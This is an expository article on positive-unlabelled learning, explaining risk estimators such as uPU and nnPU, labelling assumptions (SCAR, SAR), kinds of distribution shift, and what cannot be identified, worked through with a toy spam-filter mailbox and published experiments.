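# Learning a binary classifier when the labelled positives differ from the target positives: what can and cannot be recovered

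## Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

Positive-unlabeled learning, or PU learning, trains a two-class classifier from labelled examples of one class, the positives, and a pool of unlabelled examples that may belong to either class. Unlike ordinary supervised learning, it has no labelled negatives.

Such data arise wherever people record positive cases but not negative ones. Bekker and Davis (2020), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, point out that medical records list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed but rarely the ones a patient doesn't have. Many people with diabetes are undiagnosed. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) gives the example of a study that compares diagnosed patients with supposedly healthy controls, some of whom are undiagnosed cases. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give an example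 from molecular biology. They had 2,453 records from TCDB, a database of proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes, and wanted to find more such proteins in the much larger SwissProt database. Treating the rest of SwissProt as negatives would have been a mistake, because a manual check of 4,906 random SwissProt records not yet in TCDB found 348 that belonged there.

Most PU methods assume that the labelled positives are a representative sample of the positives the classifier will be used on. This assumption easily fails, for example when a spam filter is trained on last year's spam and spam has since changed. What a learner can still recover then depends on which steps of the standard method remain valid.

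### Risk, and a mailbox with four kinds of email

A classifier g gives each input x a score g(x), and a score above zero means "positive". A loss ℓ(g(x), y) measures how bad that score is when the true class is y, with y = +1 for positives and y = −1 for negatives. The zero-one loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Because it is flat on either side of its jump, its gradient is no use for training, so people usually train with a smoother substitute, such as the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + exp(y·g(x))), and use the zero-one loss for evaluation. The risk R(g) is the expected loss over a population, which under the zero-one loss is the error rate.

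The class prior π is the share of positives in the population. The class-conditional distributions p and n are the distributions of inputs among positives and negatives, and u is the distribution of all inputs. The posterior, πp(x)/u(x), is the probability that an example with features x is positive.

As a toy example, suppose a spam filter can distinguish only four kinds of email: lottery offers, invoices, newsletters and personal mail. Spam is the positive class. The source population is last year's mail, of which 40 per cent was spam (π_S = 0.4), and the target population is this year's, of which half is spam (π_T = 0.5). Between the two years, spammers switched from lottery offers to fake invoices, while the mix of legitimate mail stayed the same. A tenth of legitimate mail is real bills, which the filter cannot tell apart from fake invoices.

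| Kind of email | Negatives n | Source spam p_S | All source mail u_S | Source posterior | Target spam p_T | All target mail u_T | Target posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery offers | 0 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none occur |
| Fake invoices | 0.1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Newsletters | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Personal mail | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

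Ordinary PU learning involves only one population, so for now only the source matters. The best source classifier flags lottery offers and lets everything else through. It misses the spam that looks like newsletters, which is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 of all mail. That 4 per cent is the lowest attainable error, even for someone who knows every number in the table.

### Doing without negatives

Every email is either spam or legitimate, so the distribution of all mail is a mixture of the two:

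u(x) = πp(x) + (1 − π)n(x).

The labelled positives reveal p and the unlabelled pool reveals u. If π is known too, the only unknown left is n, and it follows by subtraction:

n(x) = (u(x) − πp(x)) / (1 − π).

On the source mailbox, u_S − 0.4·p_S is (0.36 − 0.36, 0.06 − 0, 0.22 − 0.04, 0.36 − 0), or (0, 0.06, 0.18, 0.36). Dividing by 0.6 gives (0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6), which recovers n exactly without any labelled legitimate emails.

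With photographs or real text there is no hope of tabulating u and p input by input. Fortunately a learner needs only averages. Write R_p⁺ for the average loss over positives when "positive" counts as the right answer, and R_p⁻ for the average loss over the same positives when "negative" counts as right. R_n⁻ and R_u⁻ are the corresponding averages over negatives and over everything, again with "negative" as the right answer. Multiplying the mixture equation by ℓ(g(x), −1) and summing over all inputs gives R_u⁻ = πR_p⁻ + (1 − π)R_n⁻, and so

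(1 − π)R_n⁻ = R_u⁻ − πR_p⁻.

The left side is the part of the risk that seemed to call for labelled negatives. The right side has none in it. Since the full risk is R = πR_p⁺ + (1 − π)R_n⁻, it becomes

R = πR_p⁺ + R_u⁻ − πR_p⁻.

The formula counts the whole unlabelled pool as negative, then subtracts the loss this wrongly adds for the positives hidden in it. For the classifier that flags only lottery offers, R_p⁺ is 0.1, R_u⁻ is 0.36 (the share of all mail it flags) and R_p⁻ is 0.9, so the formula gives the correct risk, 0.04 + 0.36 − 0.36 = 0.04. For a classifier that also flags newsletters, it gives 0 + 0.58 − 0.4 = 0.18. The formula ranks the two correctly without any labelled negatives.

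*Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, 2014) gave an early version of this rewriting, R = 2πR_p⁺ + R_u⁻ − π. The two versions are equivalent whenever the two losses at any score add up to one, ℓ(t, +1) + ℓ(t, −1) = 1. The zero-one loss satisfies this condition, but the hinge loss, the usual choice for support vector machines, does not, and using it in the 2014 formula adds a spurious penalty proportional to π. On pairs of handwritten digits with π = 0.9, the hinge loss gave an error of about 9.9 per cent for all nine pairs, the same as labelling every example positive. The ramp loss, which satisfies the condition, gave between 1.4 and 8.9 per cent.

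However, no convex loss can satisfy the condition, and training with a non-convex loss may stop at a poor solution. *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015) avoids this problem by using different loss functions for the positive and the unlabelled examples. The three-term formula above holds for any loss, and it is convex for a linear model if the loss is convex and satisfies ℓ(t, +1) − ℓ(t, −1) = −t.

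All of this assumes that π is known. Estimating it is a separate problem, and the harm from a wrong value varies. Du Plessis and colleagues showed that using a guess π̂ in the 2014 formula changes the weight on missed positives from π to 2π̂ − π, while the weight on false alarms stays at 1 − π. If π̂ is half of π or less, the weight on missed positives is zero or negative, so the learner is not penalised for them and learning collapses. For larger guesses, the harm depends on π. Guessing 0.3 when the truth is 0.4 has the same effect as training for a population with 25 per cent positives. Guessing 0.8 when the truth is 0.9 is like training for 87.5 per cent, which hardly matters.

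### Estimates below zero

In practice, each of the three averages is replaced with an average over a finite sample, which gives the unbiased PU estimator (uPU). "Unbiased" means that, for a fixed classifier, the estimator is right on average over repeated samples, though its value on any one sample may not be sensible.

Suppose someone labels ten source spams, all of which happen to be lottery offers, and draws 100 unlabelled emails, of which 33 are lottery offers where 36 would be typical. Such a draw is not unusual. The estimated error rate of the classifier that flags only lottery offers is then 0 + 0.33 − 0.4 = −0.07, though an error rate can't be negative and the true one is 0.04.

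A fixed rule on four kinds of email can reach such a value only by chance, but training a large neural network can push the estimate towards it. The term −πR_p⁻ falls as the network gives the labelled positives higher scores. In the population, R_u⁻ rises at the same time, because the unlabelled pool contains similar positives whose scores also rise. A network flexible enough to memorise the labelled examples can raise their scores without changing those of the unlabelled ones, so −πR_p⁻ falls and R_u⁻ stays the same. The estimate can then fall as low as −π if the loss never exceeds 1, and without limit if the loss is unbounded.

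Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*. They trained a small network to tell even from odd handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard image collection, using 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabelled images. For comparison, they trained the same network on 100 positives and 50 labelled negatives. The estimated PU risk on the training data kept falling and became negative. On test data, the PU-trained network did better than the supervised one at first but ended up worse. A linear model trained on the same task did not have this problem, which suggests that the network's flexibility caused it.

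Their repair uses the fact that R_u⁻ − πR_p⁻ stands for (1 − π)R_n⁻, which cannot be negative. So they put a floor under it:

πR_p⁺ + max{0, R_u⁻ − πR_p⁻}.

This is the non-negative PU estimator, or nnPU. During training, whenever a small batch makes the difference negative, the algorithm takes a step that pushes it back up, undoing some of the memorisation. The floor biases the estimate upward because it can only raise it, but for a fixed classifier with some loss on negatives, the bias shrinks exponentially as the samples grow. With the MNIST sample sizes, a prior of one half, a loss of at most 1 and an average loss on negatives of at least 0.1, the paper's bound puts the chance of a negative difference below 0.04 per cent.

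That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it applies to a classifier chosen before anyone sees the data, whereas training searches a vast family of classifiers for the one with the lowest estimate. Kiryo and colleagues also bound the error of the trained classifier, but that bound includes a measure of how flexible the family is, and for a family that can fit anything, the measure does not shrink with more data. For deep networks, the case for nnPU is mostly experimental, but the experimental evidence is good. On four image, text and tabular datasets with 1,000 labelled positives each, uPU overfitted every time and nnPU fixed the overfitting. nnPU also beat supervised training with a few hundred labelled negatives on three of the datasets and roughly tied with it on the fourth.

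In the same experiments, giving nnPU a prior π that was 10 or 20 per cent too high sometimes lowered the test risk, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 20 per cent too high was the best setting tried. Values that were too low did more harm than values that were too high. Kiryo and colleagues suggest that a larger π makes the floor take effect more often, which further reduces the overfitting seen with uPU. If so, the gain comes from one error happening to offset another, and it would be unwise to count on it elsewhere.

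Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, proposed a simpler repair, the absolute value:

πR_p⁺ + |R_u⁻ − πR_p⁻|.

When the difference is negative, minimising its absolute value pushes it back towards zero, so this method works with ordinary training code and has no extra step size to tune. It also keeps reducing the labelled-positive term, πR_p⁺, which nnPU's corrective step then leaves out. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that its accuracy was similar to or slightly better than nnPU's. In the unlucky mailbox sample, where uPU gave −0.07, nnPU gives 0 and the absolute value gives 0.07. Neither recovers the true value of 0.04; they only stop training from pushing the estimate to impossible values.

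*A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) calls the truncation ad hoc and replaces it with a different surrogate. But newer work, including *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026), still builds on the older estimators.

### One sample or two

So far the unlabelled pool has been a fair sample of all mail. Whether that is true depends on how someone collected the data.

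In the two-sample setting, which statisticians call case-control, the collector draws labelled positives from p and, separately, unlabelled examples from u, so the formulas above apply unchanged. In the one-sample setting, the collector draws a single sample from u and labels each positive in it with probability c, the label frequency. The remaining examples form the unlabelled pool, which has a lower proportion of positives than the population. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, give the proportion of positives in this pool as (1 − c)π/(1 − cπ). For example, if 400 of 1,000 source emails are spam and users report a quarter of the spam, 900 emails remain unlabelled, of which 300 are spam. The proportion of spam is then one third in the unlabelled pool, compared with two fifths in the population.

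This seemingly small gap biases the two-sample formula, however much data there is. For the classifier that flags only lottery offers, R_u⁻ computed on the leftovers is 0.3 instead of 0.36, so the estimated risk is 0.04 + 0.3 − 0.36 = −0.02. The negative value comes from this bias, not from memorisation or bad luck, and a floor at zero would only hide it. Putting the labelled positives back into the pool when computing R_u⁻ removes the bias, because the two groups together are the original fair sample.

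Wang and colleagues compared seventeen PU methods and found that many published comparisons had not returned the labelled positives to the unlabelled pool. On one version of CIFAR-10 with one-sample labels, doing so raised uPU's accuracy from 80.2 to 85.9 per cent and nnPU's from 82.0 to 85.5. On a harder split of the same images, uPU rose from 66.2 to 77.2 and nnPU from 74.3 to 77.7. The best of the seventeen methods reached 87.1 and 79.1, so with this correction both older estimators are within about two points of the best result. The correction also brings uPU level with nnPU on the first split. One likely reason is that the benchmark kept the training checkpoint with the best validation score, which would stop uPU before it overfitted badly.

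In the single-sample setting, the fraction of examples that are labelled is a property of the population, equal to cπ. In the two-sample setting, the collector chooses the size of each set, so the ratio of the sizes doesn't measure any property of the population, as *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) notes.

### Selected completely at random

The mixture equation is true of any population with two classes. The assumption about labels enters one step later, when a learner uses the labelled examples to compute averages over p. Elkan and Noto gave the assumption its name, "selected completely at random", or SCAR. In their notation s = 1 means that an example has a label, and SCAR says

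Pr(s = 1 | x, y = 1) = Pr(s = 1 | y = 1) = c.

If every positive has the same chance c of getting a label, whatever its features, then in the one-sample setting the probability that an example with features x has a label is c times its posterior probability of being positive. One can therefore train an ordinary classifier to separate labelled from unlabelled examples and divide its output by c. Ranking examples from most to least likely positive doesn't require the division.

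Without SCAR, the labelled examples follow a distorted version of p, which Bekker and Davis write as (e(x)/c)·p(x). Here e(x), the propensity score, is the probability that a positive with features x gets a label. If e(x) is constant, the labelled examples follow p. If e(x) varies, two of the three terms in the PU risk, πR_p⁺ and πR_p⁻, are wrong because the learner computes them from labelled examples, while R_u⁻ is unaffected because it uses only unlabelled examples.

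In the mailbox example, suppose users report lottery offers but never spam that looks like a newsletter. The labelled spam then follows (1, 0, 0, 0) instead of p_S = (0.9, 0, 0.1, 0), and the subtraction gives (−0.07, 0.1, 0.37, 0.6) for the negatives. The lottery entry is impossible because it is negative. The newsletter entry is 0.37 instead of 0.3 because the unreported spam newsletters are counted as legitimate mail. This second error is in a way worse, because the value looks reasonable. More data would not help, and neither would the non-negative or the absolute-value repair, since both treat an impossible value as sampling error. Labels from another population, such as last year's lottery spam used to filter this year's invoices, corrupt the same two terms.

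## How labelled positives can differ from the target positives

Suppose the owner of the spam filter has last year's labelled spam and this year's unlabelled mail, and knows that half of this year's mail is spam. It is tempting to put these straight into the PU risk, as if old spam could stand in for new. Subtracting π_T·p_S from u_T ought to leave the legitimate half of this year's mail. Instead it leaves

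(0 − 0.45, 0.5 − 0, 0.2 − 0.05, 0.3 − 0) = (−0.45, 0.5, 0.15, 0.3)

for lottery offers, invoices, newsletters and personal mail. In the estimated risk, these are the costs of flagging each kind of email. The costs of letting each kind through are π_T·p_S, or (0.45, 0, 0.05, 0). Letting mail through is cheaper for everything except lottery offers, and this year there are no lottery offers. So the classifier marks every target email as legitimate and misses all the spam, for an error of 50 per cent. The best possible classifier flags only invoices. It wrongly flags the real bills and misses the spam newsletters, each 5 per cent of all mail, for an error of 10 per cent.

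The corrections for negative estimates make this worse. Flagging newsletters and personal mail adds 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.45 to the estimate, which cancels the −0.45 for lottery offers. A classifier that flags everything except invoices therefore has an estimated risk of zero, the lowest possible value under both nnPU and the absolute-value formula, even though its true error is 90 per cent.

Accuracy suffers similarly on real data. Sakai and Shimizu (2019), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation on Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, trained classifiers to tell even digits (the positives) from odd ones in MNIST. 0s and 2s made up 10 per cent of the even digits in the source and 90 per cent in the target, with 4s, 6s and 8s making up the rest. The odd digits stayed the same. Combining source positives with unlabelled target images gave an error of 47.1 per cent, which is close to guessing and worse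 than the 33.7 per cent from training on source data alone.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested nnPU on harder shifts. They trained it both on target unlabelled data alone and on pooled source and target unlabelled data, and reported the better result. When the labelled positives were photographs of cats and dogs, the target positives were planes and cars, and the negatives were deer and horses, nnPU's error was 47.5 per cent, against 7.7 per cent for a reference classifier trained on target labels. When the labelled positives were spam from 2005 and the target mail was from 2007, nnPU's error was about 41 per cent, against 0.6 per cent for the reference. The change in spam may not explain the whole gap, because the legitimate mail also differed. The 2005 set relied on emails from the company Enron, and the 2007 set came mostly from a university server.

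### Kinds of mismatch

A learner's options for handling a mismatch depend on what stayed the same. In the mildest case, the labelled positives are an uneven selection of the positives in a single population. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, named this case "selected at random", or SAR, after a similar term in missing-data statistics. The propensity score e(x) may now vary with x, so the labelled positives follow p_S(x) = e(x)·p_T(x)/c, where c is the average of e(x) over all positives. Labelled positives can therefore occur only where target positives do.

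Sometimes e(x) is known, for example when a hospital has a written protocol for whom to test. If its doctors test both ill and healthy patients but record only the positive results, e(x) is the chance of a test times the chance that a positive result is recorded.

Papers differ on what counts as SAR. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* requires e(x) to be above zero for essentially every positive, so that no kind of positive goes entirely unlabelled. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, require only that the support of the labelled positives lie inside that of the target positives. They point out that this condition allows a labeller who picks the same example every time, which would make learning impossible, so they also limit how under-represented any group of positives may be.

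Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, exclude labelling that depends on variables missing from the data, such as a patient's income. Averaging over income still gives a value of e(x) for each x, so the formula for p_S still holds. But one could no longer work out that average from a testing protocol, and the average would change whenever the mix of incomes did.

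Mansouri and Ben-David also define a looser setting, positive covariate shift. Here the input determines the class, and labelled positives may come from anywhere except regions where the target has only negative inputs. They may therefore include kinds of positive that the target lacks, such as last year's lottery offers, which rule out SAR. The mailbox still doesn't fit this setting, because its newsletters and invoices can be either spam or legitimate.

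Under plain covariate shift, the input distribution of the whole population changes from u_S to u_T, but the posterior at each input stays the same. In Sakai and Shimizu's version, the learner has a fair sample of the source positives and unlabelled data from both populations. Their example is predicting a disease in one city from data gathered in another, where the patients differ but those with the same features have the same risk. The mailbox example violates the requirement of a constant posterior, because an invoice had no chance of being spam last year and has a 90 per cent chance this year.

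Under arbitrary positive shift, the source and target positives may differ in any way, and the posterior may also change. Hammoudeh and Lowd assume that the negative distribution is fixed, n_S = n_T, that both class priors are known, and that the learner has unlabelled data from both populations. The labelled examples must still be a fair sample of the source positives. One of their examples is mapping man-made land cover across a national border, where the natural terrain is much the same on both sides but roads differ because of local materials and regulations. The mailbox example also belongs in this setting.

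A fixed negative distribution and covariate shift are different assumptions that rarely hold together. If the posterior stays the same while the mix changes among inputs that could belong to either class, the mix of negatives generally changes too. Both assumptions hold only when the change is confined to inputs that are certainly positive, apart from a uniform rescaling of the others. Sakai and Shimizu's even digits meet this condition because a 4, for example, is always even and therefore always positive.

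The term "positive-only shift" can mislead. Sakai and Shimizu use it for a change in the positives while the negatives stay fixed. Mansouri and Ben-David treat it as another name for their positive covariate shift, but the definition of positive covariate shift involves no second population of negatives that could stay fixed or change.

If both classes may change, the learner needs more information about the target. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) uses two small unlabelled sets from the target with different, known shares of positives. Each set is a mixture of p_T and n_T, so the two sets give two equations in these two unknowns. *Importance-Weighted Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Distribution Shift Adaptation* uses a few labelled positives and some unlabelled data from the target.

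| Setting | What may change | What must stay the same | Unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR labelling | Each positive's chance of getting a label | The population | Target |
| Positive covariate shift | The mix of labelled positives, including kinds absent from the target | The class of each input | Target |
| Covariate shift | The mix of all inputs | The posterior at each input | Source and target |
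| Arbitrary positive shift, fixed negatives | Positives, posterior, class prior | Negatives | Source and target |
| Arbitrary positive shift, nothing else assumed | Anything about the labelled positives | Nothing | Target |
| Negative-only shift | Negatives, class prior | Positives | Target is enough |
| Shift of both classes | Everything | Nothing | Source and target, plus extra information about the target |

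When every positive is equally likely to be labelled, as SCAR assumes, a method designed for the weaker SAR assumption can be less accurate than one designed for SCAR. Teisseyre and colleagues compared one method of each kind under this condition. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the SCAR method reached 81.0 per cent accuracy and the SAR method 71.8. On four small tabular datasets, the two were within two points of each other, though the SAR method took about three to fourteen times as long to train.

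### When only the negatives change

A shift in the negatives alone is harmless if the labelled positives are fair and the learner has target unlabelled data and knows π_T. Sakai and Shimizu use the three-term PU risk with π_T as the class prior, computing the two R_p terms from source positives and R_u⁻ from target unlabelled data. The same formula failed above, but it is correct here because p_S = p_T and the negatives affect the risk only through u_T, which already contains the target negatives.

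For example, suppose spammers had kept sending lottery offers, half of this year's mail was spam, and more people had started to get their bills by email. If the distribution of legitimate mail is now (0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the distribution of all mail is (0.45, 0.2, 0.2, 0.15). Subtracting half of p_S leaves (0, 0.2, 0.15, 0.15), and doubling that gives exactly the new distribution of legitimate mail, without using last year's unlabelled mail.

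In the digits experiment, Sakai and Shimizu also tried the reverse case, changing the mix of odd digits and keeping the mix of even digits fixed. The combination that had failed with 47.1 per cent error now had 19.9 per cent, compared with 32.9 per cent for training on source data alone. The same formula works when the class prior changes and both class-conditional distributions stay fixed.

"Harmless" means only that the learner can still estimate the risk correctly. If the new negatives look more like positives, the lowest attainable error goes up.

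### Hard cases

Diagnosed patients are the standard example of SAR. *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer’s disease* assumes SAR and lists reasons why some patients go undiagnosed. Doctors may mistake cognitive changes for normal ageing, or fail to follow up complaints from patients in under-represented groups, and some patients lack access to care. *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans’ Electronic Health Records* adds that patients with severe or specific symptoms are more likely to get a label than those with mild or vague ones.

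Whether SAR is enough depends on how the labelled positives differ from the target positives. If doctors diagnose mild cases less often, e(x) is low but not zero for those cases. If they never diagnose some form of the disease, e(x) is zero there, and the labelled records contain no examples of it. If the diagnosed patients come from one hospital but the classifier is for another, uneven labelling may be only part of the mismatch, because the two hospitals may also treat different populations.

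Intrusion detection has long involved attack types that did not exist when the labels were gathered. In the data for the 1999 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, the test records include attack types that are absent from the training records, according to the University of California, Irvine, which hosts the data. A new attack type can be described formally as a positive with e(x) = 0, which the stricter definition of SAR does not allow. If the labels also include attacks that have since died out, even the looser definition fails. Covariate shift does not describe the case any better, because the source contains no examples at those inputs and so gives no information about the posterior there. Arbitrary positive shift with fixed negatives does cover it, as long as normal traffic has stayed much the same.

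Sometimes the labelled positives include negatives, for example when users report real bills as spam. This is label noise, which is a different problem from biased selection. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2016) models the labelled examples as a mixture βp + (1 − β)n, where p and n are the distributions of positives and negatives, and β is the share of labelled examples that really are positive. At any noise level, the labelled examples are a mixture of the same two distributions that make up the unlabelled data. Biased selection generally produces a distribution that is not such a mixture, and the paper's model assumes no selection bias within either class.

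Suppose a fifth of this year's spam reports are legitimate mail and the rest are a fair sample of spam. The reports then follow 0.8·p_T + 0.2·n, or (0, 0.74, 0.14, 0.12). The subtraction gives (0, 0.26, 0.26, 0.48) for the negatives, which is a mixture of four-fifths legitimate mail and one-fifth spam. A learner that used these numbers would still correctly flag only invoices, but it would estimate its error at 26 per cent when the true error is 10 per cent.

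A fake invoice that looks exactly like a real bill is a correctly labelled positive, even though some legitimate emails have the same features. Ambiguous positives like this are easy to mistake for noise.

### A warning sign, and mismatches without one

The −0.45 for lottery offers in the first calculation is a warning sign. If the labels were fair, u_T(x) would equal π_T·p_S(x) plus a contribution from the negatives, which cannot be below zero, so π_T·p_S(x) could not exceed u_T(x) at any input. Lottery offers would then make up at least 45 per cent of this year's mail, but there are none. With real data, one would compare regions instead of single inputs. In any region, π_T times the fraction of labelled positives that fall there should not exceed the fraction of unlabelled examples that do by more than chance allows.

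Detecting the mismatch this way requires knowing π_T. Jain and colleagues define the largest share of a mixture that a given distribution could make up, and for p_S in u_T that share is zero. Someone who used this share as an estimate of π_T would conclude that this year's mail contains no spam, and the contradiction would disappear. An overestimate of π_T can make fair labels look unfair. Invoices are 90 per cent of this year's spam and half of all mail, so even if the labels were a fair sample of this year's spam, any guess for π_T above about 0.56 would give invoices a negative remainder.

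Even with the right π_T, a mismatch may be undetectable. Suppose users report this year's fake invoices but never the spam that looks like a newsletter. The labelled spam is then all invoices, and subtracting half of its distribution from u_T leaves (0, 0, 0.2, 0.3). No entry is negative, but the implied legitimate mail contains no bills and too many newsletters.

A formal test can miss this as well. If the labelling is fair, the labelled examples have the same distribution as the positives. That distribution is unobserved, so Teisseyre and colleagues approximate it. They assume that π is known and start with the labelled examples, then add the unlabelled examples that a classifier scores as most similar to them until the set makes up a share π of the data. They then test whether the labelled examples look like a random draw from this set. In their experiments, the test detected several kinds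 of biased labelling. In the mailbox, however, the set would consist of all the invoices, since these are exactly half the mail. The reported invoices would look like a random draw from that set, so the test would not detect any bias.

In that example the classifier still makes the right decisions, and only its error estimate is wrong. A much worse case can be just as hard to notice. Suppose last year's spam consisted of imitation newsletters (40 per cent) and imitation personal mail (60 per cent), while this year's mail is the same as in that example. Half of last year's spam distribution is (0, 0, 0.2, 0.3), which fits inside u_T and leaves only invoices as legitimate mail. The learner flags all newsletters and personal mail, lets every invoice through, and estimates its error at zero, although the true error is 90 per cent.

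If spam had stayed the same and legitimate mail had turned entirely into bills, the labels and this year's unlabelled mail would look just as they do here, but the same classifier would be perfect. Last year's unlabelled mail would show that invoices had risen from 6 to 50 per cent of all mail, but not whether the new ones were fake. Kumagai and colleagues call the type of shift "generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabeled data", so choosing the setting requires knowledge of how the data arose.

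## What cannot be recovered without further assumptions

In the last mailbox example, the same data fitted two opposite accounts of what had changed, and a classifier that was perfect under one misclassified 90 per cent of emails under the other. In the same way, every impossibility argument for PU learning describes two worlds that have the same distributions of labelled and unlabelled data but different correct answers. A learner gets the same data in both worlds, so it gives the same answer, which must be wrong in at least one of them. More data cannot help, because the two worlds cannot be distinguished even when the distributions are known exactly.

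### Labels, ranking, posterior and risk

Whether an answer is wrong depends on what one wants to recover. A spam filter must decide whether each email is spam. Investigators who can check only a hundred cases a day need a ranking, with the most likely positives first. A doctor weighing a risky treatment needs the posterior probability, and anyone deciding whether to rely on a classifier needs to know its risk.

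The posterior is the most informative of these. Together with the distribution of target inputs, u_T, it determines all the others. The classifier flags inputs whose posterior is above one half, the ranking sorts inputs by their posterior, and the risk is the average chance of a mistake over u_T. The reverse does not hold. Under SCAR with an unknown label frequency, a learner can recover the ranking but not the posterior, so it cannot determine the cut-off.

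Even the ranking and the class prior together may not give the best decisions. In the source mailbox, 40 per cent of mail is spam. Flagging the top 40 per cent of the ranking to match takes in all the lottery offers, which are 36 per cent of mail, and enough newsletters to make up the other 4 per cent. Only 18 per cent of newsletters are spam, so most of the extra flags are false alarms, and the error is about 6.5 per cent, compared with 4 per cent when only the lottery offers are flagged.

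Estimating the risk of a given classifier does not require the full posterior. Claesen et al. (2015), in *Assessing binary classifiers using only positive and unlabeled data*, reduce the problem to estimating π, the share of positives among the unlabelled examples, provided that the known positives are a random sample of all positives. The fraction of positives the classifier catches can then be estimated from the labelled positives, and the fraction of examples it flags from the unlabelled data. Together with π, these fractions determine the rates of missed positives and false alarms.

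The same arithmetic gives a badly wrong estimate when applied to last year's spam and this year's mail. A classifier that flags only invoices catches none of last year's spam, so the calculation counts all of this year's spam as missed and all the flagged invoices as false alarms. Spam and flagged invoices each make up half of this year's mail, so the estimated error is 100 per cent. The true error is 10 per cent, which is the lowest any classifier can achieve.

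### Positives that never get a label

Suppose the inputs fall into four equally common cells, and every labelled positive comes from cell 1. The target positives could be the inputs in cells 1 and 2, or those in cells 1 and 3. Half of all inputs are positive either way, so knowing the class prior does not help to tell which is correct. A perfect classifier exists in each case, but the two classifiers disagree on cells 2 and 3.

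| Cells flagged | Error if cells 1 and 2 are positive | Error if cells 1 and 3 are positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 and 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 1 and 3 | 50% | 0% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 25% | 25% |

Any decision about cell 2 is wrong in one of the two worlds, and so is any decision about cell 3. The error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to at least 50 per cent, which means at least one is 25 per cent or more. Deciding by coin toss doesn't avoid this, because it only averages the rows of the table.

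The 25 per cent figure depends on the sizes of the cells, and the error can be much higher with other sizes. Suppose the labels come from a region containing 2 per cent of the inputs, and the other 98 per cent splits into two halves, one positive and one negative. Every classifier then has an error of at least 49 per cent in one of the worlds, which is hardly better than guessing.

Mansouri and Ben-David rule out such cases by limiting how much the labelled positives can under-represent the target positives. They also give an error bound that drops this limit and allows the labelled positives to come from any distribution. That bound includes the distance between the distributions of the labelled and target positives, which does not shrink as the learner collects more examples.

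### Rare positives, or rare labels

Now let every positive have some chance of a label. In the one-sample setting, write h(x) for the probability that an example with features x gets a label, and r(x) for the posterior. Then

h(x) = e(x)·r(x),

where e(x) is the propensity score. The data reveal h, but not how it splits into e and r. Suppose users report one in five emails of some kind, so that h = 0.2. These emails may all be spam, of which users report a fifth. Or only a fifth may be spam, and users report all of it. Anything in between fits too, such as r = 0.5 and e = 0.4.

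*When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) makes the same point about the likelihood, which measures how well a model fits the data. Each labelled example adds ln(e·r) to the log-likelihood, and each unlabelled one adds ln(1 − e·r). Since e and r appear only as a product, all pairs with the same product fit equally well, so maximising the likelihood cannot determine e and r separately.

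According to the paper, earlier work solved this by letting e depend on fewer features than r. That restriction alone is not enough. Suppose 10 per cent of insured patients and 5 per cent of uninsured patients have a diagnosis, and an ill patient's chance of being diagnosed depends only on insurance. The disease may be half as common among the uninsured, or it may be equally common and doctors may diagnose half as large a share of uninsured cases.

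Suppose 20 per cent of insured patients are ill and half of them have a diagnosis. Among the uninsured, either 10 per cent are ill and half of them have a diagnosis, or 20 per cent are ill and a quarter of them do. In both cases, 5 per cent of the uninsured have a diagnosis, and the chance of a diagnosis depends only on insurance.

The ambiguity can lead to much worse decisions even when the class prior is known. Suppose a clinic sees equal numbers of patients with chest pain and patients with dizziness, and a fifth of each group has a diagnosis. In one scenario, all the patients with chest pain are ill but doctors diagnose only a fifth of them, while a fifth of the dizzy patients are ill and doctors diagnose them all. In the other scenario, the two groups are reversed. In both, 60 per cent of patients are ill, and the best classifier for that scenario has an error of 10 per cent. But a learner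 that cannot tell which scenario is true can guarantee an error of at best 40 per cent, by declaring everyone ill. It also cannot tell which group is more likely to be ill, so it cannot rank the patients.

The data do put a lower bound of h on the posterior, because e cannot exceed 1. Bekker and Davis use this bound to identify reliable positives, since an input that is labelled more than half the time is more likely positive than not. Where labels are scarce, few inputs can be classified this way.

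Elkan and Noto state, without a formal proof, that no progress towards the posterior is possible without an assumption about which positives get labels. Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues show in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data* (2022) that infinitely many pairs of propensity score e and posterior r fit the same data. One pair sets e to 1 everywhere, which treats every unlabelled example as negative.

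Many methods assume that inputs with a higher posterior are also more likely to get a label. Gerych and colleagues show that this is still too weak. For any whole number N above 1, take

r = h^(1/N) and e = h^((N−1)/N).

The product is h, and both factors rise with h, as the assumption requires. At h = 0.2, the posterior is about 0.45 if N = 2 and about 0.58 if N = 3, so the decision changes.

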